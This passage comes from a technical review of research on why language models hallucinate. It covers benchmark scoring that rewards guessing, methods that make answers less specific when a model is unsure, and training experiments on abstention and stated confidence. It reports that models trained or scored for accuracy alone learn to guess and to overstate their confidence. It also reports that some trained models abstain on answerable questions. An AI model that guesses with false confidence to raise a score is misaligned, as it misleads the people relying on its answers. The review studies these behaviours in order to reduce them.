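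*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) takes that approach to commercial systems that look up documents before they answer. It deducts 4 points per error, which sets the threshold at 80 percent, but the systems are given only the question, not the scoring rule. The score therefore reflects how cautious each product is as sold rather than how well it follows instructions about scoring.

Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out most of the ways people express doubt. Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy" but defend it as better than using only right and wrong. Under their rule, "probably 10 March 1879" gets the same score as the date alone, and a correct year may get no credit. They also define a broader goal called behavioral calibration, which is for a model to give the most useful response in which its confidence is at least *t*. The model in the worked example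 would then give the year at a threshold of 75 percent and the decade at 95 percent. This definition covers how precise an answer should be as well as when to abstain, but a test can reward coarser answers only if its answer key accepts them and gives them suitable credit.

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the academic Wei Xing accepts the mathematics but argues that OpenAI's solution would spoil ChatGPT as a product, because users want confident answers to any question. Xing adds that checking whether an answer is certain enough takes more computation than guessing, so overconfident models are also cheaper to run.

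The evidence on users is mixed. People thought less of a medical search engine that said "I'm not sure", but not of sports advisors who confidently gave a range. Xing's argument is therefore stronger against abstentions and hedges than against coarser answers, which still give the user some information. The objection about extra computation applies more to the consistency check, which needs two answers and a comparison for every question, than to a model that has learned when to hold back and answers only once. Kalai and colleagues also argue that knowing one's limits can take less computation than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori.

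Caution has not stopped companies from releasing models either. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it declined most SimpleQA questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon gives no full answer to more than a third of the questions in AA-Omniscience. Both tests consist of hard questions, so models presumably decline users' questions far less often.

### Changes in scoring since 2025

Some scoring has changed since the preprint appeared in September 2025. Two months later, Artificial Analysis cited it as a reason for making AA-Omniscience subtract wrong answers from right ones. The test's prompt, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but does not give the size of the penalty, so the rubric is only partly disclosed. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that also deducts 1 point for each wrong answer.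 With this penalty, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 50 percent. Kalai and colleagues consider that threshold better than zero, but not suited to every use.

Some research tests state their full scoring rules in the prompt. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), which tests models that process images and video, uses two versions. In one, a right answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 25 percent sure. In the other, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, which raises the threshold to 80 percent. One model, InternVL3.5 38B, answered 99.2 percent of a set of text questions under the first rule and 98.4 percent under the second.

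All of these are new tests or additional figures, and none changes the main score of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed. They argue that such additions will have little effect while the best-known leaderboards still rank models by accuracy. The changes also mostly concern how tests score silence. AA-Omniscience gives a partly correct answer 0 points, the same as an abstention, so a model that gives only the year of a birth loses a point if the year is wrong and gains nothing if it is right.

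## Experiments that make answers less specific after they are written

A scoring rule can encourage a model to give only the year of an event, but developers can also edit an existing model's answers down to the year. Ellinger and Groh tested the simplest version of this. They asked models when prominent people were born and died, cut every full date down to the year, and graded the resulting answers. The share of correct answers rose from 38 to 75 percent for Ministral 3 3B, from 50 to 83 percent for Gemma 4 31B, and from 61 to 84 percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

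Of the answers that had not counted as correct, 59 to 67 percent therefore contained the right year. Those errors were in the day or month and did not come from a complete lack of knowledge about the person. These percentages may be slightly too high, because the grading marks a full date as wrong if the reference gives only a year, which is the case for many ancient people.

Cutting every date also removes the days and months that a model gets right. More refined methods decide how much detail to keep for each answer or each claim. Most of them leave the model unchanged.

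### Keeping what several answers share

DRAG, short for Decoding with Response Aggregation, is the method that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with GRANOLA-EQ. It has two steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. A language model reads these answers and writes the most specific statement that is consistent with all of them, or "IDK" if they have nothing meaningful in common.

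For example, ChatGPT gave three wrong birthdays for Mark Bils that share a year but not a month, so the result is "1958". This is correct, because Bils was born on 1 December 1958. A majority vote, the more common way to combine repeated answers, could only have picked one of the three wrong dates.

Drawing more answers makes DRAG's final statement less specific. Suppose a model gives the right year 95 percent of the time. Five independent answers will all contain that year about 77 percent of the time, but 20 answers will do so only about 36 percent of the time. If the statement must fit every answer, a single "1957" is enough to change "1958" to "the late 1950s".

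Yona and colleagues compared DRAG with prompts that told the model to say "IDK" when unsure. With ordinary decoding, the smaller PaLM 2 model answered 50 percent of the questions wrong. DRAG and the prompts all reduced this to between 35 and 37 percent, but the model abstained on about 20 percent of questions when told to say "IDK" and on only 7 percent with DRAG. Correct but coarse answers made up 20 percent of the total with DRAG, compared with 5 percent without it. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but the model evidently could have said something correct in many of the cases where it abstained.

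DRAG requires a model that can combine answers. Ellinger and Groh tested it on four newer models, having each model write 20 answers per question and then combine them. On their scale, which rewards correct detail and deducts a point for each error, DRAG improved six of eight combinations of model and subject (dates or places). It made Ministral's answers about dates worse, and the smallest model sometimes repeated parts of the prompt instead of combining the answers. Their own approach, fine-tuning, needs only one answer per question after training.

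### Replacing doubtful claims in a long text

DRAG suits questions with a single answer, but a biography may contain 50 claims, and several drafts of it may not mention the same events. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, instead edit a single draft claim by claim. In one of their examples, Google's chatbot Bard, at its 2023 launch, generated the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim would have been true without the words "very first".

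Their method, Selective Abstraction, uses the same model throughout:

1. The model writes a response.
2. It splits the response into short claims, each stating one fact about one subject.
3. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a ladder of increasingly general versions, each of which follows from the one before, and rates those as well.
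5. The procedure keeps the most specific version with a confidence above the threshold, or drops the claim if no version qualifies.
6. The model combines the remaining claims into a readable text.

In one of the published examples, an open model called gpt-oss-20b wrote that the film director George Cukor was born on 4 August 1899. The true date is 7 July 1899. The ladder for this claim might look as follows, with invented confidence ratings:

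| Version of the claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Born on 4 August 1899 | 40 |
| Born in August 1899 | 45 |
| Born in 1899 | 70 |
| Born in the 1890s | 99 |
| Born in the 19th century | 100 |

With a threshold of 60, the text would give 1899. With a threshold of 75 or 98, it would give "the 1890s", as the published versions at those thresholds do. The higher thresholds remove a correct year because the procedure uses only the model's confidence and doesn't check whether the year is right.

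A ladder is useful only if each step is a more general version of the one above. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps by hand and found that 96 percent met this condition. The rest changed a different part of the claim or did not follow from the previous version.

### Measuring errors against lost information

Any method can reduce errors by leaving out information, so Goren and colleagues measure both the errors that remain and the information lost. They define **risk** as the share of claims in a text for which an automated fact-checker finds no support in Wikipedia. In a test on 500 hand-labelled claims, 92 percent of the claims the checker accepted were correct, and it accepted about 90 percent of the correct claims.

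**Coverage** is the information in the edited text divided by the information in the original. To calculate it, the researchers count how many things in Wikidata fit each claim. The information in a claim is

1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that kind)

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores about 0.39 and "born in England" about 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70 percent of the information in the claim, while deleting the claim keeps none. Wikidata omits most people, so the counts are only a proxy, but scores based on them had a correlation of 0.80 with scores based on one person's estimates for 100 claims.

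Raising the threshold lowers both risk and coverage, which gives a curve for each method. The researchers summarize each curve by the area under it. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. They tested five models on 183 biography requests from the FactScore benchmark and 76 questions on many subjects from the LongFact benchmark. The table compares Selective Abstraction with deleting every claim below the threshold.

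| Model | Area when deleting, biographies | Area when coarsening, biographies | Reduction, biographies | Reduction, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 36% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 26% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0 | 40.3 | 14% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9 | 41.1 | 10% | 10% |

Coarsening did better than deletion in all ten comparisons. The reduction averaged 20.68 percent for biographies and 13.24 percent for LongFact, and the largest was 35.61 percent. Most of the benefit seems to come from replacing doubtful claims instead of deleting them, and less from the ladder. Selective Abstraction was only 7 to 8 percent better on average than letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without a ladder, and it was very slightly worse on biographies by gpt-oss-120b.

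DRAG did worse than Selective Abstraction on these long texts. With five drafts per question, its risk at the same coverage averaged 16 percentage points higher on biographies and 26 points higher on LongFact. Telling the model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty was also worse than Selective Abstraction, by 12 and 10 points respectively. Models can thus write suitable coarse claims, but a general instruction to do so does not achieve most of the benefit.

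### Widening an answer to meet an error limit

A threshold of 75 does not mean that 75 percent of the remaining claims will be true, because models' stated confidence is often wrong. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, start from a limit on the error rate and work out how vague the answers need to be to meet it. Their method builds several versions of each answer:

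1. A small model, Llama 3 8B, answers a question 100 times, and a larger one, GPT-4o, groups the answers that mean the same thing.
2. The most common answer forms the first set. GPT-4o then adds the answers most similar to it, until the set covers 20 of the 100 responses, then 30, and so on up to all 100.
3. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and, as far as possible, none outside it.

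The method prioritizes similarity over frequency because a set of unrelated answers is hard to describe. If the most common answer to a question about the date of Brexit is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often. The method also gives GPT-4o the answers as the beliefs of an imaginary respondent, because otherwise GPT-4o tends to ignore the false ones and write a claim that does not reflect the smaller model's answers.

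The singer Pepi Litman was born in Ternopil, a city in western Ukraine. The most specific answer for her birthplace was Kyiv, which is wrong. A broader answer, a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, is also wrong. An even broader answer, a major cultural centre of Ukraine, is correct.

To decide how wide the sets must be, the researchers set aside half of the questions for calibration and use a procedure called Learn-Then-Test. For each width, it tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit, and accepts the width only if the calibration data reject that hypothesis. A simple version of the test uses the bound

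*p* ≤ exp(−2*n*(limit − observed error rate)²)

where *n* is the number of calibration questions. For SimpleQA, *n* is 2,163. If 35 percent of the answers at some width are wrong, the bound is about 0.02 for a limit of 38 percent and 0.18 for a limit of 37 percent. At the usual 5 percent level, the data would support a promise of at most 38 percent errors, but not 37. Jiang and colleagues use a tighter bound that works in the same way.

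The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability such as 95 percent, the average error rate will stay within the limit. It assumes that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, so it doesn't apply when a user asks about more obscure people than the calibration set contains. Even when it applies, it covers the average over many questions, so a particular answer may still be very likely to be wrong.

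Accuracy rose as answers became less specific on both SimpleQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. On the other half of the questions, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA, it was close to the guaranteed minimum, so the method made answers only slightly vaguer than that minimum required. When the researchers instead asked Llama to be less specific, it often replaced names with "someone" or "something", and its accuracy did not match the requested level.

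Jiang and colleagues report that the small model became more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. But they changed the grading to count any true generalization as correct, however broad. They told the grader to accept "Somebody wrote it" as an answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. GPT-4o's published accuracy of 38.2 percent comes from the original grading, which requires the specific answer, so the comparison shows little about which model is more useful.

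Goren and colleagues offer a similar way to choose the threshold for Selective Abstraction. When they calibrated the threshold on 30 percent of the prompts, the average risk on the rest was close to the target. Their proof assumes that claims are exchangeable, meaning that a new claim is statistically no different from those used for calibration. This assumption can hold only roughly, because claims in one biography are often wrong together. When they calibrated on LongFact and tested on biographies, risk remained broadly in line with the targets, but the trade-off was worse.

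### Training a model to do the rewriting

Sampling 100 answers for every claim would be impractical in a chatbot, so Jiang and colleagues used 3,770 of their rewritten answers to train Llama 3 8B as a claim rewriter. The rewriter receives a claim and an instruction to make that claim less specific until the model "would guess", is "somewhat confident" or is "confident" that it is true. It edits another model's finished text, so it does not change how that model answers.

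The researchers tested it on claims from biographies, which were not in its training data. All the rewriters made the claims more accurate, including a Llama model that was given the same instruction but not the training. The trained versions followed the requested level of confidence more closely. They left the founding date of the United States, 4 July 1776, unchanged at every level. For a man named Miguel Díaz, they kept "May 8, 1994" at the lowest level and changed it to "in the year 1994" at the middle one.

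At the highest level, the rewriter produced a worse sentence, which stated that Díaz was born on a day that is not a common birthdate. This is a new, unsupported claim rather than a less specific version of the date. For the film director Tadashi Imai, who died in 1991, the rewriter first changed a false "1999" to a time between the 1960s and 2000, which is true. It then changed this to a statement that the date of his death is uncertain or not specifically known. The date is well known, so the rewriter had turned a gap in the model's knowledge into a false claim about the historical record.

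### Checking claims against evidence

Systems that retrieve documents can check claims against that evidence instead of relying only on the model's own confidence. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) score how well the available evidence supports each claim in a draft. They keep a claim if its score is high enough. Otherwise, they try one coarser version and omit the claim if that version also scores too low. For example, if the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but does not give the year, the edited text mentions Geneva and leaves out the year.

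They score the result with overcommitment-aware utility, which is the average number of points per claim. A supported claim earns 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in its less specific form, an omitted claim earns 0, and an unsupported claim loses 1. On 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 wrote in response to LongFact prompts, the method raised this average from 0.846 to 0.913. The share of remaining claims that were supported rose from 92.3 to 98.7 percent. A selector that always chose the right version would have scored 0.936.

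Deleting weak claims without trying a coarser version scored 0.902, so coarsening added only about 0.01. The gain was small because, according to the published totals, the method made only about 260 claims coarser, or 2 percent of the total, and left out about 620. When a strong model is mostly right and the editor has evidence to consult, coarsening can save few claims from deletion. The weight of 0.6 given to coarser claims is also arbitrary, and a user who cares mainly about the missing detail would value those claims less.

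The choice of thresholds mattered more. With fixed thresholds, the method was so cautious that it scored 0.852, barely better than the unedited draft. Huang and colleagues then chose thresholds on separate data, allowing only those that kept a statistical upper limit on unsupported claims at or below 10 percent. They do not call this a full guarantee, because they used the same data to choose the thresholds and to check them.

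### Errors that a model repeats

Without outside evidence, all of these methods fail when a model is consistently wrong. At a threshold of 75, the edited biography of George Cukor still gives his date of death as 11 August 1993, at age 94. He died in January 1983, aged 83. The method made his correct birth year vaguer but left the false death date unchanged, because the model was more confident in the death date.

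Goren and colleagues measured how well confidence separates true claims from false ones for gpt-oss-120b. The model's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance, and the best measure based on word probabilities reached 0.69. Coarsening still did better than deletion, by about 27 percent, when they used word probabilities, so its advantage does not depend on one particular measure of confidence, although the number of errors left in the text does depend on which measure is used.

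In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers to the same question all meant the same as the first. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between answers became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. DRAG cannot help with self-consistent errors, because all the samples agree on the wrong detail. If the trend continues, sampling will detect a shrinking share of the errors models still make.

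A measure of disagreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. Asking a model whether its answer was true also worked less well for self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 compared with 0.67 to 0.85 for the others. The second result is more informative, because the first follows almost directly from how the researchers defined the two groups.

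A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, adding this classifier raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

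### The cost in time

Writing and rating ladders takes many extra steps. In a small test on ten biographies, Selective Abstraction increased the average time per response from 109 to 281 seconds for gpt-oss-120b and from 8.5 to 80 seconds for gpt-oss-20b, even though it processed the ladders for different claims in parallel. With a threshold of 80, the text kept 76 percent of its information and the larger model's risk fell from 81 to 64 percent, which means most of the claims were still unsupported. Letting the same model reason for longer took 231 seconds and reduced the risk only to 79 percent.

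### Answers too vague to help

At high thresholds, the text can become almost empty. With a threshold of 98, the biography of Cukor keeps 18 percent of its information and ends with the statement that he was an older adult at the end of his life. Its risk falls from 70 to 17 percent, but few readers would want it. Jiang and colleagues' rewriter likewise replaced a claim about how many one-day international matches the cricketer Carl Rackemann played with the statement that the number is a positive integer. Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness could make weak systems look trustworthy, and recommend always reporting both the share of claims that are supported and how much supported detail remains.

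To test whether the edited texts were still useful, Goren and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compare 100 of them with the originals, without labels showing which was which. The model judged each pair three times. The majority of its judgments favored the edited text in 58 pairs and the original in 21, and the rest were ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the model's majority judgment on 25.

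The preference depended on which model wrote the text. For the four open models, the edited version won 55 comparisons and lost 9. For GPT-5.2, it won 3 and lost 12, although this model had the largest percentage improvement on biographies. In many of those losses, the two versions were about equally correct and the original was more detailed. The exact split is uncertain because there were only 20 pairs per model, but a model that makes few errors has less to gain from giving up detail.

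## Training experiments that strengthen or weaken the habit

Training experiments can help show where a model's habits come from, because researchers can change one part of the training, keep the rest the same and see how the answers change. Methods that edit finished answers reveal little about this because they leave the model unchanged. Most training experiments affect whether a model answers or how it hedges, and only a few are about how precise the answer is.

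### Training on facts the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning may teach a model to guess. If the example answers contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining, training rewards it for stating things it does not know. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a PaLM 2 base model. The researchers asked the model each question 170 times, with different example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

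The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early but a lot if it continued for long. After training only on unknown facts until it could reproduce them all, the model correctly answered 56 percent of questions on facts it had previously known well, compared with 98 percent after equally long training on well-known facts. Learning new answers to "Where is X located?" also made the model worse at other kinds of question, such as "Who founded Y?" Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers without a basis in its knowledge.

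Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in newer models but explained it differently. They taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while training on codes lowered it by at most 4. If the model had only learned to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. The researchers conclude that new facts overwrite old ones about things with similar names. When they added a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier outputs, the drop in accuracy in their main experiment shrank from about 15 points to 2.

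This explains why a model loses facts it could once recall, but it doesn't rule out a learned habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts the model had previously recalled well, but a new tendency to guess would show up mainly on questions it could not answer.

In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half unknown facts and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". The model then answered 59 percent of new questions instead of all of them, and was right on 62 percent of those it answered, up from 43 percent. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43 to about 36 percent and wrong ones from 57 to about 22 percent. The same questions can therefore teach a model to answer or to abstain, depending on whether the training examples pair unknown facts with answers or with "I don't know".

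### Rewards for right answers only

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, as an accuracy benchmark does. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions with several paragraphs of accompanying text. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence.

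Training with right-or-wrong rewards raised the model's accuracy on this task from 40 to 63 percent. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed but calibration got worse, with the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy growing from 0.40 to 0.46. The model's confidence also no longer tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50). These results show that right-or-wrong rewards can make a model overconfident on new tasks. They don't show whether such rewards make it abstain less, because Damani and colleagues did not count abstentions.

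In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with a fifth option, "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and the reward for abstaining, *r*, varied between runs. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

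| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Before training, both models abstained on about 7 percent of the questions. In the first row, the threshold equals the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, so abstaining never scores better than guessing, and both models stopped abstaining. Qwen's errors rose from 27 to 39 percent. Only the reward changed between rows, which makes this the kind of experiment that Naboulsi's study of invented citations lacked. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the trend is much larger.

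Granite ended up abstaining on every question because it originally got 47 percent of them right. Answering them all would earn slightly less than zero on average, so a model that can't tell which of its answers are right does better by always abstaining. Qwen got 68 percent right, so answering would earn it more than it would earn Granite. To choose a reward for abstaining, a developer therefore needs to know how accurate the model is and how well it recognizes its own errors.

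Rewards also reinforce only behaviour that a model already shows. Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward, and with *r* at −0.25 it never abstained afterwards. Jha and colleagues tried teaching it to abstain first, by fine-tuning it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30 percent of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with *r* at −0.5, it got 35 percent right and 26 percent wrong. They compare this favourably with the untrained model, which got about half wrong. But the run without the extra step got 66 percent right and 34 percent wrong, so the abstentions removed 31 points of correct answers and only 8 points of errors.

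### Training a model to give only the detail it can support

Abstention rewards affect only the decision to answer. In the most direct experiment on precision, Ellinger and Groh fine-tuned four models to choose a level of detail themselves. The questions asked when and where 1,640 prominent people were born and died. For each question, the researchers took these steps:

1. They had the model answer 20 times.
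2. They looked for the finest value that at least 16 of the answers shared. If the answers named different days in 1879, this value would be the year.
3. They rewrote the model's own answers to state only that value, and used the results as training examples.
4. If the answers were usable but 16 of them did not share even a coarse value, the training example became "I don't know".

The targets depend only on what the model repeats, not on the correct answer, so each model had different ones. The smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, had 89 examples with an exact day and 748 with "I don't know". The largest, Gemma 4 31B, had 1,318 with an exact day and 105 with "I don't know".

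Ellinger and Groh then asked about people who were not in the training data. The table shows the results before and after training as percentages of all questions. A correct coarse answer counts as right. The shares of wrong and missing answers are derived from the published scores.

| Model and subject | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, dates | 14 → 56 | 86 → 14 | 1 → 30 |
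| Ministral 3 3B, dates | 38 → 70 | 61 → 10 | 0 → 20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, dates | 61 → 70 | 39 → 20 | 0 → 10 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | 50 → 63 | 48 → 36 | 2 → 2 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, places | 31 → 48 | 65 → 8 | 4 → 44 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | 44 → 32 | 56 → 6 | 0 → 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, places | 40 → 65 | 59 → 18 | 0 → 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 59 → 61 | 40 → 39 | 1 → 0 |

A control experiment on LFM shows that the choice of training target caused the improvement. The researchers trained one copy on the shared values and another on single ordinary answers to the same 2,045 questions. They rewrote the ordinary answers in the same way but kept their original detail. The share of right answers about dates rose from 14 to 58 percent in the first copy and fell to 13 percent in the second.

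Cutting every date down to the year, a much cruder method, raised the untrained Ministral model's accuracy to 74.53 percent, slightly more than training did. But cutting also removes correct days and months. On the researchers' scale, which deducts a point per error, trained Ministral scored 0.30 for dates, compared with 0.15 for the cut answers, partly because the trained model could also abstain. Qwen also scored higher with training, although that difference could be chance, and LFM did about equally well either way. Gemma scored lower with training, at 0.16 compared with 0.30 when the researchers cut its dates to the year.

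Training also removed useful information. Ministral's errors about places almost disappeared, but mainly because it now declined to answer 62 percent of the questions, and it gave fewer correct answers than before. When errors aren't penalized, all four models score lower on places after training, so the method is worthwhile only for users who consider a wrong birthplace worse than no answer.

Like DRAG, the method fails on errors that a model repeats. For example, the chemist Harold Urey was born on 29 April 1893, but Gemma originally gave 29 January 1898. All 20 of its sampled answers had the same wrong year, and after training it answered "1898".

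### New subjects and Gemma's lost abstentions

Ellinger and Groh tested whether the models had learned a general skill by asking them kinds of questions that were not in the training data, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. Before training, LFM answered that Jean Racine wrote the *Henriade*. After training, it answered that a French author wrote it, which is correct because the author was Voltaire.

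All four models gave more correct answers to these questions, with gains of 11 to 33 percentage points. The researchers also compared each model's answers before and after training. They ranked a correct answer above an abstention, an abstention above a wrong answer, and a more specific correct answer above a less specific one. For the three smaller models, the answers given after training won far more of these comparisons than they lost. Qwen's won 39 percent and lost 12 percent.

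Gemma won 14 percent of the comparisons and lost 47 percent. After training, it abstained on only 3 percent of the questions, down from about half. Its correct answers rose from 25 to 36 percent, but its wrong answers rose from 24 to 61 percent. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons it lost, it had replaced an abstention with an error.

Ellinger and Groh suggest that requiring 16 matching answers may be too lenient, but they did not retrain the models with a stricter requirement. The choice of people may also have contributed. Gemma had so much information about these prominent figures that only about 2 percent of its training examples on them were abstentions, compared with 22 percent for LFM. A model trained almost entirely on answers may learn to always answer, even when the examples are carefully coarsened. If so, the same procedure could weaken the habit in one model and strengthen it in another.

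The researchers also compared the models with stock answers that are true but give almost no information, such as "an author" for who wrote a book. The trained models beat the stock answers in 32 to 34 percent of cases, up from 7 to 25 percent before training, but lost in 48 to 64 percent. The stock answers can't be wrong, so this result mainly reflects how many errors the models still made.

There is better evidence that the models learned when to be less precise. On all three sets of new questions, every model was more likely to give a less precise answer than before training if the original model had been less confident. The odds of a less precise answer were 1.3 to 11.3 times as high for the least confident quarter of answers as for the most confident quarter. Ellinger and Groh mostly used one training run per model, so another run might give somewhat different results.

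### Rewarding finer correct answers

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) is about the opposite concern, that models often give a vague answer when they could give a more exact one. For example, a model gives Barack Obama's birthplace as the United States when it could have named Honolulu or even the hospital.

One training method has two stages. In the first, the model answers a question. If the answer is correct but general, the training target is a more specific correct answer. If it is wrong, the target is "I don't know". In the second stage, a correct answer at level *j* earns 1/√*j* points, where level 1 is the most specific. Abstaining earns 0, and an error loses 1 point.

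The second stage favors a coarser answer when the model is too unsure of the specific one. Suppose the day is level 1, the year level 2 and the decade level 3, and a model is 40 percent sure of the day, 90 percent sure of the year and 99 percent sure of the decade. Its expected rewards are −0.20 for the day, 0.54 for the year and 0.56 for the decade, so the decade is the best answer by a small margin.

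The first stage is riskier because it replaces "United States" with "Honolulu" whether or not the model knows the city. This resembles the training on unknown facts that Gekhman and colleagues warned about. Ellinger and Groh avoid this for dates by using only values the model already produces on its own.

InFact increased both detail and caution. Llama 3.1 8B's informativeness score on GRANOLA-EQ, a test with answers at several levels of detail, rose from 53 to 64. On TriviaQA, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 47 to about 20 percent. The share answered correctly also fell, from 54 to 47 percent, so most of the improvement came from the model declining to answer.

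The trained models showed signs of the expected side effect. Among 200 of their errors, 13 percent came in answers much longer than the original model's, and the researchers suspect the models had learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness. They also acknowledge that their method may teach a model to abstain when its answer is partly correct, which would discard the correct part.

### Rewards for honest confidence

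Other researchers leave the answer as it is and train the model to state how confident it is. In addition to their right-or-wrong reward, Damani and colleagues tested one that also scores the model's stated confidence *q*, from 0 to 1:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy.

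Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of being right about a birthday. If it gives the date with a confidence of 0.9, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, an average of −0.09. If it states a confidence of 0.4, it scores 0.64 when right and −0.16 when wrong, an average of 0.16. Stating the true probability *p* always gives the highest average score, which is *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

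The logarithmic score would not work here in place of the Brier score. The honest model would average −0.27, and it could raise that to 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of 0.

The Brier reward changes how a model hedges but still encourages it to guess. An "I don't know" with zero confidence earns 0, while a guess given with an accurate confidence of 1 percent earns slightly more on average. As with accuracy scoring, the best level of precision depends on the answer key. If only the full date counts as correct, an unsure model does best by giving a full date with low confidence.

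With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B was about as accurate on the training task as with the right-or-wrong reward, but its calibration error was 0.03 rather than 0.37. On the six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 rather than 0.46. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula written differently. In its tests, the share of wrong answers given with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 89 to 4 percent.

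The benefit of calibration training does not always carry over to new subjects. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, kept a model's answers fixed and trained only its statements of uncertainty, using trivia and search questions. With a Brier reward, calibration error on those subjects fell from 42 to 16 percent, but on school mathematics it was 33 percent, about the same as without training. When they replaced the right-or-wrong labels with a target based on how much the model's repeated answers varied, the error on mathematics fell to 3 percent. The second method corrected the model's overall level of confidence but did not make it better at spotting which mathematics answers were wrong, since both versions had an AUROC of about 0.67.

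### Putting doubt into words

A confidence score helps only if someone reads it, so some researchers train models to express doubt in their answers. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) describes an early version of this approach, in which the model always answers but adds a phrase showing how likely the answer is to be right.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker at any step of its reasoning that seems unreliable. A correct answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and earns nothing with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when the answer has less than about a 57 percent chance of being correct.

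The marker is a kind of hedge that software can act on, for instance by looking up the fact before the model gives its final answer. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38 to 59 percent. Accuracy rose from 18 to 29 percent, probably in large part because the share of replies with a final answer in the required form rose from 59 to almost 100 percent. When the marker was combined with a probe of the model's activations, the system sent 88 percent of wrong answers to a document search, compared with 15 percent before training.

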